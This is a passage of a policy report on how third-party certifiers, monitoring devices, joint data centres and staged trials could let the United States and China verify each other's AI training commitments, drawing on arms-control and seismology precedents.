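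Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection cannot expose what the rival's intelligence services already know, which weakens this argument. If AI helps those services learn more from satellites and hacking, a host may lose less by admitting a certifier. Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to facts that outsiders cannot otherwise discover, such as how a laboratory divides its chips among experiments.

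Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the proof of compliance must be separable from everything else the equipment could reveal. The inspected state must also be able to check what the certifier collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant secrets would not be enough. Engineers would have to measure what each device reveals, including when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its outputs with other data. The certifier would also have to delete its records after an agreed time.

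In the example task, a certifier that gave a yes-or-no verdict each quarter would release one answer a quarter. If it instead published an hourly figure for the share of chip-hours it had accounted for, it would release 2,184 figures a quarter, and a rival could use them to see when the site was busy or under repair. Continuous monitoring would still be useful for early warning, but the readings could stay at the site and only an alarm would have to be sent out.

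Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six narrow verification tasks. Daley describes the idea that the method could protect a whole monitoring system against a state as conjecture.

### What an inspector could learn

Some secrets would mainly help a thief who wanted to copy a program, and others an attacker who wanted to stop it.

| Information | Use to a thief | Use to an attacker | Needed for the example task? |
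|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the site | Little | Aiming missiles or planning sabotage | Already declared |
| Number and type of chips | Shows how much a rival is investing | Shows which sites matter most | Yes, but not in the published result |
| Job schedules | Suggest when a new model is due | Show when an interruption would do most damage | Yes |
| Training methods | Could save months of research | Help in poisoning data or finding software flaws | Only for jobs that the certifier reruns |
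| Model weights | Give the thief the finished model | Help in finding ways round its safeguards | Only inside a sealed rerun |

Of these secrets, the weights are the easiest to turn into a finished product. A model with 70 billion weights, the size of Switzerland's Apertus, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and would fit on a memory stick. Training methods might be more valuable in the long run because a thief could also use them to build the next model.

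Keeping locations secret matters less for commercial sites, since satellites reliably find large data centres. But an army that depends on AI would not want a rival to know where all its chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to secret places. Devices inside would keep monitoring the chips without revealing where they were. Researchers still have to find out whether this can work.

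### Recruited staff

A foreign service could get the certifier's secrets by recruiting one of its employees. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Vetting would reduce this risk but not remove it. If each of the 60 people needed to cover one site in each country had a 1% chance of working for a foreign service, the chance of at least one spy among them would be 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). With 600 people, it would be over 99%. A certifier should therefore assume that it employs a spy, and make sure nobody can open sensitive records alone or carry them out of the building.

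### Hacked networks

On 13 April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers tried to break into the OPCW's network from a hired car parked at a hotel next door in The Hague. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reprints the Dutch government's account. The men had arrived on diplomatic passports, and the wifi hacking equipment in the boot was already running when Dutch military intelligence stepped in. The Dutch, who had British help, escorted the officers out of the country.

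The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Dutch officials could not say whether that investigation was the motive for the attempted hack, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed the Dutch accusations as "big fantasies" (DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018)).

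An American indictment alleges that two of the officers had succeeded with the same method in Switzerland in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* says they broke into the wifi of a Lausanne hotel hosting a conference on doping in sport, and from there into a Canadian official's laptop. Their colleagues then entered the computers of the official's organisation in Canada. An AI inspector staying in a hotel near a data centre would be exposed to the same attack.

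The group also allegedly published private or medical information about some 250 athletes, after altering some of the documents. Anti-doping agencies act as certifiers when they tell other countries whether athletes have followed the rules. A government that expected an adverse finding on its AI program could likewise publish altered files to discredit the certifier. If the certifier gave both governments a digital fingerprint of each record when it was made, the alterations could be detected.

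In 2012 a hacker group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than 100 experts, which it had taken from an old IAEA server that the agency had already shut down (DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012)). An outside specialist thought the data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, not inspections, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. The theft is weak evidence about how well the agency guards its inspectors' files.

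The 2019 intrusion at the United Nations was more serious. The Associated Press's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack* describes an internal document that listed 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones. The hackers reached administrators' accounts, which control all the others. They also cleared the logs, so the UN could not determine who they were or how much they had taken. A certifier in that position could not tell Washington or Beijing which of their secrets had leaked.

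Breaking into computer systems costs less now that models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can do it, and a small certifier might have few people watching for intruders.

### Surveillance by the host

The country where a certifier has its headquarters can protect it. The Netherlands is responsible for the OPCW's security, and Dutch intelligence was watching the Russians as they scouted the area two days before it stopped them. The same service could also watch the OPCW. The United States hosts the UN in New York, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's video conferences there.

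Moving a certifier's headquarters to another country would only change which intelligence service had the opportunity to spy on it. The certifier would be safer if it kept job records at the inspected sites and sent only verdicts to its headquarters.

### Equipment that shows the certifier less

An information barrier could check the records without showing them to the inspector. At the example site, this would be a sealed computer that took in the job register and the meter readings, added up the chip-hours, and showed a green light if at least 68% were accounted for. The Trilateral Initiative planned a box for plutonium based on the same principle. But a false register would produce a false green light, so the certifier would also need its own evidence of what the chips had done.

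Monitoring devices attached to the chips could supply some of that evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines two types that engineers might add to existing machines. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, and an analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as power use. The certifier would check whether the data and readings fit the jobs in the register.

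The tap could give the certifier a cryptographic commitment instead of the data itself. This is a short string that identifies the data without revealing it. If the operator later disclosed the data, the certifier could recompute the string and check whether it matched. Even a small change to the data would give a different string.

The data would then go to a centre that Harack and colleagues call neutral and mutually verified. The two countries would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could read what the other sent there. For the example task, it could work like this:

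1. The taps record commitments for every job at the site.
2. The certifier picks ten jobs at random.
3. The operator sends the code, data and starting weights for those jobs to the joint centre in encrypted form.
4. The centre checks that they match the commitments.
5. It reruns part of each job to see whether the register gives the right number of chip-hours.
6. It reports a pass or a fail and erases the data.

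Ten picks would very probably expose a hidden run, as with reruns in Lugano, so the developer would not have to send the centre any other jobs.

The centre could also test finished models with questions that the developer never sees. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for keeping the questions secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass the test.

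A dishonest tester could use secret tests to extract the developer's information. Weights would be fairly safe if the centre released only a yes or a no for each test. The 140-gigabyte model contains about 1.1 trillion bits, so stealing it one bit at a time would take about three million years at 1,000 tests a day. Training methods would be less safe, because a test could secretly check whether the developer's code used a particular technique. A single "yes" might save a competitor months of work.

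Both governments would therefore need to approve the test program, even if the questions stayed secret. Harack and colleagues also propose "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims, but they accept that these may never be perfect.

None of this equipment would find a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to do that. These methods need little new technology, but whistleblowing and interviews work only if someone who knows about the cheating reveals it or lies unconvincingly.

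### How ready is it?

The two 2025 studies give different impressions of how soon this equipment could work. Harack and colleagues gave a five-year estimate for verifying rules on data-centre computing. They also thought that devices placed beside the chips might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install, and expected new security features inside the chips to take several years.

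Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They thought each could eventually verify compliance on its own, though their summary gave no date. Until researchers made substantial progress, they expected that cheats could get round the technical layers. For example, nobody yet had a reliable way to spot code written to fool a partial rerun.

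The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer might build a working tap in months, but showing that a determined government cannot fool it would take much longer.

Progress since then has mostly helped with commercial secrets. Harack reported in April 2026 that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had run a demonstration in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on one another's private data. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data sealed while the chip works on it. Google's August test with AVERI used similar hardware.

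Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could already use the OpenMined method at scale. But confidential computing was not designed to stop great powers, and Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to bet on it holding if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A more complete system would still need "a few years" of work. So the 2025 estimate has not shortened much for a certifier that has to protect state secrets.

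| Equipment or method | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available with little preparation | Much the same |
| Confidential computing | Built into some leading chips | Tried with real developers; not trusted against great powers |
| Taps and sensors beside the chips | Unsolved technical problems | Small pilots, such as Amodo's single rack |
| Jointly checked data centre | A proposal | Still a proposal |

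### Who would build and check the equipment?

The two governments would need to trust the certifier's staff less but the equipment's maker more. China would suspect a sealed American device of spying, and after the Crypto AG affair it might suspect a Swiss one too. The United States would worry that a Chinese device at a Chinese site had been rigged to give a passing result.

Advanced AI chips are a poor place to put the monitoring, because nobody can check a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices with a narrow purpose. These don't need the latest manufacturing technology, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory. Some parts could be simpler still, such as a fibre-optic splitter, which divides a light signal without any electronics, so nobody could hide a program in it. The computer that reads the copied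 signal would still need checking.

The countries could also build more devices than they need and take some apart. Suppose each device monitors 1,000 chips, so the example site needs 100, and engineers dismantle ten at random from each batch of 100. To hide a training run on 32,000 chips, the host would have to rig about 32 devices. The engineers would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one, assuming they could recognise it. However, a spy might need only one rigged device to steal a secret, and the engineers would have a 10% chance of picking that one.

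Dismantling samples therefore protects the rival against cheating better than it protects the host against theft. The host's best defence is to control the only cable out of the monitoring room, so that a hidden bug could not send data out. The host could then check that each outgoing message was the agreed verdict. Repairs and software updates would need the same care, because either side could use them to change a device that had passed inspection.

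### Which candidates gain most

The equipment would help most where a candidate's main weakness is that it might leak.

| Candidate | What the equipment would improve | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty agency | Less for spies to steal; fewer expensive specialists at each site | Years of negotiation |
| Neutral state | Less reliance on its intelligence service's honesty; fewer inspectors | Pressure from both powers; need for their consent |
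| AI safety institutes | Could test models without holding the weights | Most belong to American allies |
| UN bodies and WAICO | Little for member governments to leak | UN politics; WAICO's ties to Beijing |
| Private firms | Small teams would not have to guard model weights | No right to enter without a contract |

Switzerland would probably gain most. It has engineers who could check the equipment, and joint construction would ease some of the suspicion left by Crypto AG. Its shortage of inspectors would matter less because the devices could monitor the chips continuously. The 60 people needed for two staffed sites could then cover several more, visiting each to inspect the seals, choose jobs to rerun and investigate alarms.

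## Could several bodies share the work?

Several bodies could share the work of certifying AI programs, just as arms inspectorates already divide theirs. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, a technical secretariat runs the sensors, and member countries judge for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear test. A council of 51 countries would vote on whether to send inspectors, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). Pierce Corden, a former American arms control official, counts sensors at 280 of the 321 planned sites and says inspectors would deal with events that the sensors leave ambiguous.

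Several bodies could divide a US-Chinese certifier's six jobs, but each handover between bodies would create a weakness that a single agency might not have.

| Job | Who could do it | Weakness at the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | American and Chinese specialists meeting in Singapore, with the ITU defining the record format | Inspectors may read a term differently from the people who wrote it |
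| Building the equipment | Engineers from both countries working together | Inspectors can't repair a device until both countries' engineers arrive |
| Inspecting | An inspection company and a specialist evaluator, under contract | The team may find a problem but have no power to act on it |
| Holding the data | The inspected site, with digital fingerprints of each record kept elsewhere | The host can withhold a record when the certifier asks for it |
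| Judging the result | A secretariat that both governments control | The judge relies on evidence that other people collected |
| Hosting the staff | Switzerland | The host's intelligence service can watch the staff |

China would care most about who writes the standard. Dong complains that decisions about models such as Anthropic's Mythos rest mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and wants tests that third parties can repeat. If Chinese specialists helped write the test, Beijing might accept a foreign company running it.

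Engineers have begun to design equipment that neither side has to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that both sides could check it later. The device is still only a design, and whoever maintained it would need access to the site.

Dividing the work among several bodies makes it harder for a foreign service to forge a clean report but easier for it to obtain secrets. Suppose the service has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three bodies. If it must corrupt all three to forge a report, its chance of success is 0.1% (0.1³). If corrupting any one of them is enough to obtain a secret, its chance is 27% (1 − 0.9³). The bodies should therefore share results instead of raw records with each other wherever they can.

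Handovers also take time. If the inspectors spent five days writing up a worrying result, the secretariat five days judging it and the governments five days deciding what to do, 15 days would pass. That is just over half of the 29 days the forbidden run in the example task takes when the site uses all its chips.

### The joint paper of November 2026

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. It draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how broad goals for governing AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". It presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

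Oversight, proof and infrastructure could all help with the example task. Inspectors could provide oversight by reading the job register and questioning staff. Proof could come from rerunning a sample of jobs and comparing the results with fingerprints made when the jobs first ran. Infrastructure could include the meters and network taps around the chips. If a different body handled each kind of evidence, a cheat would have to deceive all of them.

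The paper also covers how to do research on verification that both countries trust. Shih and colleagues warn that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. Their abstract doesn't mention a third-party certifier, but it refers to "mutually acceptable arrangements", which could mean either a neutral body or direct inspection.

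The paper commits neither government to anything, but it shows that specialists from both countries can agree on what to study. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification research as suitable for cooperation. It assessed whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Research on checking a job register is less risky in these ways than research on making a model more capable.

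### One quarter at the example site

Suppose the two governments set up a secretariat in Geneva. Its governing panel has two Americans, two Chinese and a chair whom both governments accepted before the agreement took effect. A director runs the secretariat and signs its reports. A Swiss inspection company and a specialist evaluator supply the technical team under contract. Engineers from both countries have built and checked 100 devices that each monitor 1,000 chips.

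Deadlock could first arise before the quarter begins, because either government may veto any inspector. If each rejected half the candidates at random, only one in four would remain, and the secretariat would need 240 candidates to fill the 60 posts for one site in each country. To stop a government from causing deadlock by rejecting everyone, the agreement could keep the previous quarter's team in place until both governments approved replacements.

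In a normal quarter, the devices record fingerprints of the site's jobs, and the team reruns ten jobs in the jointly checked data centre. If the evidence accounts for 94% of the site's 218 million chip-hours, the unexplained 13 million are less than a fifth of the 69 million that a forbidden run needs. The director then reports to both governments, without a panel vote, that no such run took place.

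In another quarter, the fingerprints from a hall of 32,000 chips don't match the register from the first day. On day 29, the unexplained chip-hours pass 10% of the quarterly total and set off an alarm.

The team does not yet know whether anyone has cheated. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other possible causes of a mismatch, such as a cosmic ray that changes one bit in a computer's memory or software that mishandles an unusual case. If cheats can pass off every mismatch as a fault, the checks won't deter them, but an agreement that treats every fault as cheating will soon collapse. The post therefore recommends finding the typical false alarms before the system goes into use. Even if each device gave a false mismatch on only one day in a thousand, the site's 100 devices would produce about nine a quarter.

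Seismologists had a similar problem in 1958, when experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss a nuclear test ban. British delegates proposed a network of 160 to 170 listening posts on land. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet side expected this network to leave about 20 suspicious events a year for inspectors, while the American side expected 100. Because estimates for the same network can differ this much, an AI agreement should not rely on each government's own estimate of the false-alarm rate.

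The agreement gives the team one week to examine the devices and rerun jobs from the hall. The team reports its findings but does not speculate about the operator's motives. The director then has a week to decide how many of the chip-hours to count as explained. Two weeks is about as long as this can safely take. If the site switched every chip to the forbidden run on the day of the alarm, the unexplained total would reach 55 million chip-hours after 14 days, which is 80% of what the run needs at 40% efficiency. At 50% efficiency, the run would be almost finished.

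The two countries' engineers may disagree about whether a device is faulty. The agreement can avoid a deadlock by counting the affected chip-hours as unexplained unless reruns or power readings account for them. But the rival's engineers could then dispute working devices to make the host fail. A neutral engineer could compare the disputed device with a sealed spare. The result would stand unless four of the five panel members rejected it, so neither country could overturn it with only the chair's support.

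In the third case, the team asks on day 36 to open equipment in the hall, and the host government refuses because the chips are doing military work. Neither the director nor the panel can force the host to allow this. The director must tell both governments within 24 hours that the secretariat can't verify the hall, and this notice needs no vote either.

The host still has time to change its mind. If the evidence first accounts for the hall's chips on day 50, and the rest of the site is in order, the site will have about 38 million unexplained chip-hours, well below the limit. If the hall stays closed all quarter, the total from its chips will reach about 70 million, slightly more than a forbidden run needs. The director must then withhold the certificate, even if the navy used the chips only for weather forecasts.

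The hardest deadlock would be over how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response. Daley wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on consequences that increase in steps, from closer inspection to suspension of market access. However, closer inspection would not deter a host that is already refusing inspectors, and a panel with two members from the accused country might never approve a penalty.

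Each government could instead decide its own response within agreed limits. If the host closed 32,000 chips to inspectors, the rival could close 32,000 of its own. This would pressure the host without a vote, but both countries would know less about each other.

### Twenty years of trials

The Group of Scientific Experts is the best example of rivals preparing to verify an agreement before they had one. After a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little and wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference created the group on 22 July 1976, and it first met 11 days later.

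The group included American and Soviet experts, and Sweden, which was then neutral, provided its chairs. By the early 1990s, Chinese experts were also presenting their country's research to it, according to a United Nations document. The Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for the whole 20 years, as he, Mykkeltveit and Kværna record in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. An AI group would benefit from such continuity, because officials in Washington and Beijing might change several times before a treaty.

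The experts divided their data into two levels. Each station routinely sent a few measurements of every tremor, such as its time and strength. It sent the full recording only when someone asked about a particular event. An AI certifier could similarly collect brief job summaries every day and ask for detailed records only for the jobs it wanted to check.

Console describes three large trials:

- In 1984, stations exchanged their routine measurements, mostly through the world's weather communication system.
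- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.
- From 1995 to 2000, more than 50 countries took part in a trial of a single centre in Arlington, which listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins.

Governments opened the test-ban treaty for signature in 1996, during the third trial. The centre's software then moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna, in releases that ended in early 2002. The group had therefore given the negotiators a system that was already working. During the second trial, the United States and the Soviet Union had each hosted a centre, so neither had to rely on the other's analysis. An AI trial could likewise let each country analyse the same job records separately before comparing results.

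AI is advancing too quickly to wait 20 years. At the pace Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, AI capabilities would go through 10 to 40 cycles in that time. Even single trials were slow to arrange, and the experts ran their second one four years after agreeing on it in 1987.

Some of the delay came from old technology. Telex lines in the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, so sending the 3.1 megabytes that the experts exchanged each day in 1991 would have taken about three and a half days. Engineers can now send a job register in seconds, but faster networks will not make governments more willing to share it. Sharing is harder for AI than for seismology because a frontier developer's job records may reveal its research plans, whereas the experts could practise on natural earthquakes, which were not secret.

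Daley calls the group an imperfect model, partly because it worked within an established arms control system. For AI, he proposes short rounds of testing that governments can revise quickly, starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The UN might be a slow place to begin. In 2024, Brazil and Norway were still developing a proposal for a similar UN group on nuclear disarmament verification, after nearly two decades of scientific work on the subject (VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024)).

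### A small trial or a treaty first?

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. A trial can't remove those obstacles, but it can settle some technical disputes that politicians use as reasons to refuse verification. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and the next month Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. These experiments helped the two governments agree on new ways to check compliance with two treaties from the 1970s, which they ratified in 1990.

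American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also began a technical exchange in 1994. It ended later that decade, after American allegations that China had stolen warhead designs. A joint AI trial could end the same way, so it should involve as few secrets as possible.

The supercomputing centre in Lugano could lend 100 of its chips for such a trial. One team would sometimes hide the training of an open model such as Apertus among ordinary jobs, and American and Chinese teams would separately look for it. They could run 20 three-day rounds in one quarter, with nothing hidden in some rounds to measure false alarms. If a team caught the hidden training in 20 out of 20 rounds that contained it, the team could be 95% confident that its true detection rate was above 86% under those conditions.

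Neither government would learn anything about the other's laboratories from the trial, which should make it easier to approve. The trial would not prove that the method works on 100,000 chips, or against a government that had years to prepare. A treaty would give inspectors a right to enter, legal immunity and steady funding, but the first inspection might be a decade away. The trial could begin while diplomats negotiated the treaty, and it would give them measured error rates to use when they set the alarm threshold.

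A drawback of trials is that each side also learns where the checks are weak. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides keep the most sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error. Politicians might also use a trial as an excuse to postpone an agreement. A fixed end date and a published result would make that more awkward.

The official talks could provide the mandate. Asia Society expects them to develop separate expert and political channels over one to two years. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes also work together to develop technical capacity for verification. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral government oversight of laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate to follow. A joint trial would fit this sequence because it needs only two governments and a host.

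### Who answers for a mistake?

Critics of shared certification may object that the bodies would blame one another for a failure. If the Geneva arrangement missed a forbidden run, the inspectors might blame the devices, and the engineers who built the devices might blame the host for altering its records. The director might blame a government for vetoing the best inspectors. Each could be partly right, and neither government would know which part of the system to stop trusting.

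Several bodies could share the work, with one director responsible for the verdict. The director would sign each report and could reject a device, a record or a rerun. Each body would also sign for what it received and when, so that a later inquiry could find out who had the evidence and what they did with it. A single agency needs such records too, since its departments can blame each other just as easily.

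This works better for mistakes than for sabotage. A government could veto good inspectors, delay repairs and then call the secretariat incompetent. The director could show other countries who had weakened the inspection by publishing the number of vetoes and the length of each delay, but could not make that government stop.
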